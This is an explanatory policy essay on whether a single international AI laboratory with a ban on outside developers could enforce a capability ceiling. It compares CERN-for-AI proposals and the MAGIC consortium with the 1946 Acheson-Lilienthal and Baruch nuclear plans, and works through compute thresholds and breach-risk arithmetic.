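# A Single International AI Project as a Way to Enforce a Capability Ceiling

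## What a single international AI project is, and what it would cap

A single international AI project is a proposed laboratory that several governments would run together and that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most capable AI systems. All other developers, including companies, universities and governments acting alone, would have to stop work at that level. No such laboratory exists. Advocates who worry about safety want one mainly so that the member governments, with all the leading work in one place and under public control, could build AI up to an agreed level of ability and hold it there until researchers know how to make stronger systems safe.

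Politicians and researchers often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. They also use the name for many other plans, most of which would not prohibit anything.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as the foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many products) that are the biggest yet in computing power, data, parameter count and cost, and that may threaten national security. This definition is closer to something a regulator could measure. Under both definitions, the systems that count as frontier change over time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the frontier models of a year earlier were already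 outdated and widely available.

Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and argue that governments can control compute far more easily than the other two. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but governments can count chips and block their sale, and only a few firms control key steps in making them.

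Most schemes for limiting AI start from a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is forbidden or needs permission. This only approximates a limit on capability, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute over time. Ho and colleagues (2023) cited estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years. Developers also improve models after the main training run. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, observed that progress had come to depend heavily on later rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and on extra computation while the model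 is answering. A threshold that counted only the main run would miss both.

Once training ends, whoever holds the weights can run many copies of the model without paying for the training again. Some developers publish their weights, and users can then run these open-weight models on their own hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag of open models behind the best closed ones at more than six months in general and about three months in certain capabilities. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a limit set below the level of models already in circulation would be unenforceable from the start.

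### Why anyone would want a ceiling

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, which stays in place until those who set it agree to raise it. Weaker systems can stay in use, and companies can build products on them.

The case for putting the ceiling near human level rests on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much present-day safety work depends on people judging whether a model's behavior is good, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than they are. OpenAI itself has conceded, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out, that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. Ho and colleagues add that making systems behave as intended in unfamiliar situations may become more difficult as capability rises, just as the incentive to use them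 in high-stakes settings grows. On this argument, roughly human ability is a good place to stop because such a system could do a large share of useful work, including safety research, while people could still check what it produces. Without a deliberate stop, this stage might be short, since AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. Stopping would mean going without the benefits of stronger systems for a period whose length nobody can know in advance.

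Current AI systems already match or beat human experts in some fields and fall well short in others, so anyone who sets a ceiling at "human level" must say which abilities count. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes "pacing" automated AI research, a milder policy that avoids the term. Governments would set risk thresholds for particular research activities and, once a developer crossed one, would use incentives to move compute and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing capabilities. Pacing redirects effort away from the dangerous activity, while a ceiling limits the capabilities of AI systems regardless of who builds them or how.

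### One label, many plans

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines no single country could afford. Its member states fund it and govern it through a council in which each has one vote. CERN has never had a monopoly. The United States ran a rival collider at Fermilab, near Chicago, for decades, and no treaty prohibited it.

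According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017. People have since used the phrase for different projects. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, spoke of repeating CERN's success when she announced money for "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that a Commission spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the initiative was normally for EU countries, which could exclude Switzerland, CERN's host country. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens called for one real research centre and warned against diluting the idea. CERN itself agreed in October 2026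 to build an AI model with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains that this model is a tool for physicists and will learn from simulated particle collisions.

The number of plans that share the name is uncertain. One comment on a mid-2026 LessWrong forum post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, credits the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, with a list of 14 proposals and three existing projects. The commenter says the comment was drafted with the chatbot Claude, so the count deserves some caution. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reduces the plans to five concepts, each covering a different part of what other scholars have asked for. For a capability ceiling, it is more useful to sort the plans by who would build frontier models and whether anyone would have to stop building them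 than by name.

### Laboratories that would join the race

Petropoulos and colleagues want a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. EU and European Economic Area states would belong from the start, together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and a tiered membership could admit others later. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership body that the EU treaties already provide for. Safety is a large part of the plan, and the first of its four areas of work is research into interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and reliability. But the second is scaling promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, and the plan's stated ambition is for Europe to compete at the frontier. It would have less money than its rivals, and Petropoulos and colleagues note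 that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, address the same weakness by including more countries. Their "bridge powers" are mid-sized economies that can do serious AI work but cannot reach the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States held about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. One count for October 2025 puts US compute at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other G7 countries together at 79,000. The group cites projections that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

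Their argument rests mainly on those costs. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so countries that share it each pay less for the same result. The countries could also pool talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. In their view, the alternatives are worse. A state that imports closed models depends on a supplier who can cut it off, a state that relies on open models stays behind, and a national champion costs a great deal and still falls short. Public AI (2025) presents a similar scheme by Joshua Tan and three co-authors as an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker.

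It is unclear whether a European or middle-power laboratory could catch up with the leaders. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* estimates that such a laboratory would be two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused, while Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. The dispute matters little for a ceiling, because a laboratory that lagged would not stop the leaders from advancing, and one that succeeded would push the frontier up itself.

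### Shared research and pooled development

Another version would build no frontier models. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, has published an essay on a CERN-like body for AI safety research, with its own data centres and privileged access to the models and training data of private laboratories. Such a body could supply things that companies underinvest in, such as benchmarks and auditing tools. Its weak point, according to the essay, is that it would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies to tell it about them and would learn late. Ho and colleagues see similar problems with their own "AI Safety Project", which they also compare to CERN. They think its main difficulties would be getting access to models and drawing safety researchers away from the companies where the models are.

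Some proposals go further and pool development. Ho and colleagues also describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced systems and share them among its members. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project, rather than adding another laboratory. A merger of every leading developer would leave no competitors at first. Without a ban on rival projects, though, researchers could resign and found a new company, and investors would have good reason to fund it because falling training costs would make catching up cheaper each year.

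### Plans that would stop somebody

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would be a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can. The prohibition on everyone else, here called the outside ban, separates MAGIC from the pooled laboratories.

A joint regulator would address the same problem without a laboratory, by setting a ceiling for several separate developers and checking that they kept to it. The closest body in Ho and colleagues' scheme is the "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The most intrusive monitoring they mention is detecting and inspecting large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Plan A,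 a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified agreement between the United States and China, would also put a joint body in charge.

| Kind of project | Who builds frontier models | Ban on others? | Does a ceiling follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European catch-up laboratory (Petropoulos and colleagues) | The new laboratory, alongside existing companies | No | No. It adds a competitor |
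| Middle-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | The partnership, alongside US and Chinese developers | No | No. It adds a competitor |
| Shared safety-research institute (Chatham House) | Existing companies | No | No. It studies what others build |
| Pooled frontier laboratory without a ban (Ho and colleagues' Collaborative) | The pooled laboratory, and anyone who stays out or starts later | No | Only for its own models |
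| Exclusive laboratory with a ban (MAGIC) | The laboratory alone | Yes | Yes, if the ban holds and the laboratory keeps to the limit |
| Joint regulator | Several separate laboratories | Only above the ceiling | Yes, if the regulator can inspect and stop training runs |

### Why the ban matters more than the laboratory

The reasoning behind the last column is short. Call the ceiling L, the ability of the project's best system P, and the abilities of everyone else's best systems O₁, O₂ and so on. The ceiling holds only while

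max(P, O₁, O₂, …) ≤ L.

A project's charter can keep its own systems below the capability limit, but it doesn't bind outside developers. However well funded or careful the project is, a single outside system above the limit would break the ceiling. Any scheme that uses a single laboratory to enforce a limit therefore also needs a ban covering outside developers. The ban is not enough by itself, because a laboratory with no rivals could still decide to exceed the limit.

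Supporters of the other plans can reasonably reply that these might bring an agreement nearer. Abecassis and colleagues expect a successful partnership to give its members more say in how the world governs AI. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a capable neutral coalition might calm a race between great powers, and that it could offer states access to its technology as a reward for accepting rules. A safety institute might produce the evidence that persuades governments to set a ceiling. But none of these plans would let a government stop a training run in another country. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory, or a research centre without powers, changes nobody's incentives. It assumes that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Readers who think technical knowledge is scarcer will rate the safety institute higher than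 the post does. Its author would back a version that paused development and merged the companies, but does not expect to see one.

The same distinction affects how to read RAND's study, which proposes comparing its five concepts using Porter's five forces. This business strategy tool rates a market by the rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. The comparison is meant to help identify which concept might deliver the most value and what coordination problems stand in the way. The method suits a laboratory that has to compete, such as the one in the European blueprint, which would face richer rivals, a handful of chip suppliers and free open-weight substitutes. An outside ban would remove the rivals and entrants by law, so the analysis would then depend mainly on what member states get from the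 project and who sells it chips. The method also doesn't measure enforcement, so a catch-up laboratory could score well on all five forces and do nothing to enforce a capability ceiling.

Ho and colleagues assign the development of frontier AI to one institution, and monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips to another. An exclusive project needs both. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes two separate bodies that work together. One facility would host all frontier training runs, and an agency would verify what states do with their chips. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and import restrictions on chips would enforce this rule. In this design, the agency's powers are what reach outsiders, and they would work in much the same way if it supervised three or five laboratories,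 so the single facility needs a separate justification.

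## Why a monopoly might make a ceiling easier to hold

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, contains the first extended argument that inspection needs a monopoly behind it. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to advise on international control of atomic energy, and the committee passed the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric.

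### The case against inspection alone

The consultants started from a plan in which every country would promise not to build atomic bombs and international inspectors would check that it kept the promise. They unanimously gave this up, mainly because rivalry and fear would put more pressure on the system than any policing could withstand while national governments ran mines and plants that they could turn to making bombs. Inspection would also be difficult because the same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can supply both power stations and bombs. An inspector visiting a national plant would have to work out what its operators intended to do with the product.

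That would take many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, and those inspectors would have to keep track of individual scientists as well as accounts and instruments. Few able people would want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and might fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Constant checking would offend the host country. Governments would also suspect their neighbours of cheating, which would give them a motive to cheat too.

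The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over every "intrinsically dangerous" activity. It would control all uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and eventually build power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. About half of any large-scale atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

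A monopoly simplifies the inspector's task. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and no one has to establish what the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues ranked this among the great advantages of their plan, under which "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". They called such a mine a "red light".

Owning the plants would also let the Authority choose designs and locations that made auditing easy, whereas an inspector has to work with the plant as built. Its staff would do the leading research and so would recognize new dangers. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise explains in its account of the episode that an agency made up only of inspectors would not know enough to spot threats as they arose.

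Much of this depends on uranium being essential to any known bomb design in 1946, having few other uses, and occurring in rich deposits only in certain kinds of geology. Chips are the comparable input for AI, but they have many ordinary uses. Most proposals would allow a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, since it may be running a chatbot for millions of customers. The violation would be a training run above the threshold somewhere inside it. An inspector must therefore find out what a lawful installation is doing, a task the 1946 consultants thought hopeless. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the nuclear negotiations, notes that governments can verify nuclear developments more easily than AI developments, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. A ban on owning large clusters outside the project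 would restore the clear signal, but it would also shut down a good deal of ordinary AI business.

The consultants also had a fairly stable basis for control. They knew the boundary between safe and dangerous work would shift, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. Within three months the US delegate to the United Nations was warning that the public had overestimated denatured fuel as a safeguard. Still, the consultants could count on uranium remaining indispensable for a decade or two. Compute is a less stable basis, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount that a given capability requires.

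### What Baruch changed, and why the talks failed

That delegate was Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its ownership or management of dangerous work, and the principle that any operation outside the Authority would be an unambiguous danger signal.

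Baruch's one major change was to add enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left it out because they did not want to suggest that Washington mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the history of the Manhattan Project by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Baruch demanded immediate and certain punishment, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch thought there would be too little time for a long debate, because he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

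Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, described the proposal to Washington as a ban on producing and using atomic weapons, together with the destruction of existing stocks. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the debate that followed was a debate in name only, and neither side moved for six months.

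Soviet documents qualify that slightly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried that his position looked like opposition to any checking. In November 1946 he got Stalin's approval to call for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would presumably have kept its veto. Positions on the veto itself did not change. TIME reported in 1946 that even friendly delegates had privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic".

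The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none on 30 December (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), though some later accounts give the 31st. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and think that by mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore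 Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than narrower enforcement.

All of this is evidence about whether governments will accept a monopoly. It doesn't show whether the Authority would have caught cheats more easily than inspectors could, because the Authority never existed. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome, since this is one case and a single shock could have changed it. Later history does bear on the consultants' premise. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants that national governments own, which is close to the arrangement the consultants considered hopeless. Several more countries have built bombs since then, but many that could have done so have not. That record falls well short of the security the consultants wanted, but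 it is better than they would have predicted for inspection without a monopoly.

### MAGIC's version of the argument

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, applied the idea to AI and proposed a laboratory that would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Members would enforce a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. The laboratory's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, look for designs whose limits they could understand, and expand only once they had shown a model to be safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait. Systems would be cut off from the internet, and staff would undergo background checks and work in separate compartments. Any country could join, and members would share the benefits, starting with narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

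Many governance proposals rely on auditing a model after its developer has built it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one. They argue that overseers would have to watch the training itself and be able to abort it, and conclude that development has to happen in one centralised facility, with a moratorium outside it.

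The case for constant oversight is stronger than the case for a single facility. Monitoring during training would catch some dangers that a final audit would miss, and a model that nobody finishes has no final weights to steal. But overseers with the power to abort a run could work inside several laboratories, so the argument for a single facility also depends on the 1946 claims about rivalry and about inspectors who know less than the people they inspect.

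Hausenloy and colleagues also cite a remark by the head of the AI company Anthropic that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. This supports their distrust of audits, but it is also a problem for their remedy, because a sealed laboratory with no public users would be slow to discover such abilities, however closely it watched the training. Its best protection would be to expand in small steps and stay well below the level of capability that worried it.

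The precedents that advocates of a single project offer mostly support the ban rather than the monopoly. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no single body took over making refrigerants. Advocates cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large programme can keep a secret, although Soviet spies worked inside it. A 2023 TIME article arguing for MAGIC names CERN as the precedent. CERN has the shared funding that MAGIC would have, but it has always had competitors, while MAGIC would be exclusive.

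A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), sets out how the laboratory would relate to everyone else. Companies could not train above a moratorium threshold. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", they could work under regulation by MAGIC or a regulator it had certified, and below the danger threshold they could work freely. MAGIC would also run an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a deployed model, and hold drills to test it. A regulator that did not build AI itself could hold all of these powers.

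Together, the nuclear and AI versions of the argument include four claimed gains from a monopoly: licensed developers would have nobody to race, a violation would be obvious, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and the project would have a lead long enough to allow pauses. Imagining the same ban and ceiling with five licensed laboratories under a joint regulator helps separate the effects of the ban from those of the single laboratory.

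### No race among licensed developers

Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax". Safer designs take longer and give up some capability, while internet access and more computing power make a system more useful to customers, so the less safe system tends to win when developers compete. A developer without competitors does not face this pressure.

Most of the relief from racing would come from the ceiling. Miotti and Wasil themselves credit the compute cap with letting MAGIC do its research without getting locked into a race. If a regulator could hold five laboratories to the same limit, none could get ahead by exceeding it, and the race for raw capability would stop there too.

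The five would still compete for customers with models near the ceiling, and each would have a commercial reason to get as close to it as possible or slightly exceed it. They would also compete to be ready for governments to raise the ceiling, and a laboratory with investors and half-finished plans for its next model has good reason to lobby for that to happen soon. A single public laboratory without investors or customers would lack these motives, which a ban alone would not remove.

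Governments would still have rivalries. The 1946 consultants expected this and wanted the Authority's charter to set where plants and stockpiles would be, so that no country gained an advantage from them.

### A clear sign of violation

If only five laboratories are licensed and a sixth developer starts a frontier training run, that developer is in breach as soon as the run starts, whatever its purpose, just as it would be if only one laboratory were licensed. The signal that the 1946 consultants valued depends on a closed list of permitted operators, which can include several laboratories.

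The number of licensed laboratories affects how hard it is to police what happens inside them. Training is legal there, so inspectors have the harder job of judging how staff carry it out, such as whether they have understated a run's size or kept improving a model after the official run ended. With five laboratories, inspectors would have to do this at five sites. A single project would reduce that to one, but the problem would remain there, and that laboratory would hold the world's strongest systems.

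The consultants trusted their Authority partly because its scientists would also inspect everyone else. Those inspections would help find violations outside the Authority but would not check the Authority itself, which in their plan answered to a UN body and to national governments that it had to keep informed.

### Fewer sites, and the chance of a breach

A single laboratory would need fewer inspectors than five. If each laboratory needed 300, the number the 1946 report gave for a diffusion plant, five would need 1,500. An AI laboratory might need a very different number, but few people understand frontier training well enough to catch cheating, so the reduction could matter a great deal. A monopoly would not reduce the number of inspectors needed outside the licensed sites, because every other big data centre in the world would need as much watching as before.

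A single organisation could also design its site for inspection from the start, as the consultants wanted the Authority to do. Regulators could impose the same rules on five companies, but they would have to negotiate over existing buildings, software and trade secrets.

Fewer sites should also mean fewer chances for something to go badly wrong. As an illustration, suppose that each of five laboratories has a 5% chance every year of a serious breach, such as the theft of its best model's weights. Nobody has measured the true figure. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory suffers one in a given year is

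1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 1 − 0.774 ≈ 0.226,

or about 23%. For one laboratory it is 5%. The difference is large, but it depends on two assumptions: that breaches at different laboratories are unrelated, and that the merged laboratory is no easier or more tempting to attack than any of the five.

| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of at least one serious breach |
|---|---|
| Five laboratories, 5% each, independent | 23% |
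| Five laboratories, 5% each, half of the risk from a cause they all share | 14% |
| Five laboratories, 5% each, all of the risk from a shared cause | 5% |
| One laboratory as safe as any of the five | 5% |
| One laboratory made of five merged teams, each still carrying a 5% risk | 23% |

Having one laboratory instead of five reduces risk by less when the five could fail from a shared cause. If all five used the same flawed software, for example, one attack could breach them together, and five would be little worse than one. In the table's second row, a 2.5% yearly chance of such a common failure accounts for half of each laboratory's risk.

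If the risk comes mainly from insiders, merging the five laboratories also brings no gain when all their staff keep the same access, because there are as many possible thieves as before. A merger would help to the extent that it cut access or paid for better protection.

The single site might also attract more attackers, since intelligence services that would have divided their efforts among five targets could concentrate on one. But governments could spend on that site what they would otherwise spread over five, and a public project would have less need than a company to put its models online. It is unknown which effect would be larger. On these numbers, the single project has a wide margin, keeping its advantage until its site's yearly risk reaches about 23%, roughly four and a half times that of an ordinary laboratory.

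The measure leaves out how bad each breach would be. For safety, MAGIC would develop methods for getting the same ability out of smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that these methods could make the largest existing models much stronger if they leaked. A thief at the single project might therefore steal several years of the world's best research, while a thief at one of five projects would steal part of it. If a breach at the single site did five times as much damage as a breach at one of the five, the expected yearly loss would be the same under both arrangements, even with the single site's risk at only 5%.

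If each laboratory has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 40% for a single laboratory and 92% for five independent ones. If governments mean to keep a ceiling in place for a decade, a 5% annual risk is too high even for a single site.

The 1946 plan called for more than the minimum number of sites. The consultants feared that a host government might seize the Authority's plants, and they did not believe a UN guard could stop it. They wanted similar plants in several nations so that the others could respond to a seizure, and Baruch kept that provision. A single AI laboratory would lack this protection. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country, such as Singapore, which would make seizure by a great power less convenient but still possible. Copying the weights to sites in several countries would restore the protection,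 but each copy would be another target for theft. They also say that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That version would keep the legal monopoly but lose most of the reduction in the number of sites.

### A lead large enough to pause

A leading AI project can pause without being overtaken for about as long as its nearest rival needs to catch up. MAGIC's plan to halt whenever it cannot show that its next model is safe depends on such a lead. The lead matters because the ban on outside development will probably be imperfect and a covert project might be running somewhere. If the ban worked perfectly, MAGIC would have no rival and could pause indefinitely.

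At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. A covert project with a tenth of the official laboratory's compute would therefore reach the same level roughly two years later, and one with a hundredth roughly four years later. The delay would be longer if the official laboratory kept its methods secret, and shorter if someone stole them.

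In this estimate, the lead comes from the covert project's small share of the world's chips, and that share depends on the ban and on chip controls. Five licensed laboratories with the same total compute could have about the same lead if they shared what they learned or if one of them had most of the chips. The advantage of a single laboratory is that it can pause with one decision, though it can also restart with one. Five laboratories would each have to trust that the other four had stopped, and a regulator would have to verify it.

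Who owns the lead also matters. The 1946 consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would still be in a favourable position, because the existing plants and bombs would be on its soil throughout the transition. Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and this feature gave him grounds for the charge. An AI project built from one country's laboratories would raise the same suspicion until other members could use its results and knew that the host could not take the project back.

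Finally, a monopoly may need longer pauses than competing laboratories would. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. Suppose that five independent groups would take three years to solve a safety problem, and a single organisation would take five. With a four-year lead, the five groups would finish in time, but the single organisation would need another year. Their network of separately directed laboratories is meant to reduce this inefficiency, though they accept that it would make security and control harder.

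## Setting the ceiling and deciding when to raise it

Governments that founded a single project would have to set two limits. Everyone outside the project would face a compute threshold, which officials can apply before a training run starts because developers plan how much computing it will use. The project itself would need a limit based on what its systems can do, because its purpose is to work beyond the compute threshold.

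Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit capability everywhere, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. The single project would have the same problem with its capability limit, since it can test a model only after at least partly training it.

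### Where the proposals draw the outside line

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning everyone except MAGIC from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In a footnote, they sketch a two-tier scheme much like the one in Miotti and Wasil's companion paper, except that national regulators would audit runs between the two thresholds.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks). Their draft treaty includes no laboratory at the outset, so it is close to a detailed example of a ban enforced by a regulator. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to hand over their code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written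 permission from US and Chinese inspectors. (The commentary describes this band as needing reports but no approval; the article itself requires approval.) Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its plain-English treaty for a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Member countries could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model was not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research.

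Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold between the proposed ceilings, at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties but no ban (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

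| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval needed above this |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Hausenloy and colleagues, Scher and colleagues: ban on new runs |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ | Forethought: project's permission needed |

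Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as either ban would allow, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, since the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it. Governments can't scrap published weights, though, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them freely available. The draft therefore has a separate limit on training these models further.

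The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is also low relative to what existing hardware can do. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At that rate, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours.

Forethought's line of 10²⁷, twice Grok 4's compute, would have stopped no run whose size was publicly known when the draft appeared. Whether any developer would reach it by June 2027 was still an open forecasting question in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Companies keep most training compute figures secret, so one may have passed it already. The draft treaty would keep rivals from overtaking the project while the project paid for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Under the draft, the project has no fixed ceiling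 and is expected to build superintelligence eventually. Governments that wanted to hold the world near present abilities would need a much lower line.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to use for enforcing any of these figures. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and it infers the compute of some models from their test scores. Developers would have to declare their training runs and let someone check them.

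Compute is only a loose guide to a model's ability. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 used about a seventh of GPT-4's compute and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The DeepSeek case is more worrying for anyone setting a cap, because better methods made up for the smaller amount of compute.

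### How fast the outside cap has to fall

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. To keep outsiders at the same capability, a cap that starts at T₀ must fall after t years to

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²⁴ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the cap must fall to 10²⁴ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold that Scher and colleagues propose.

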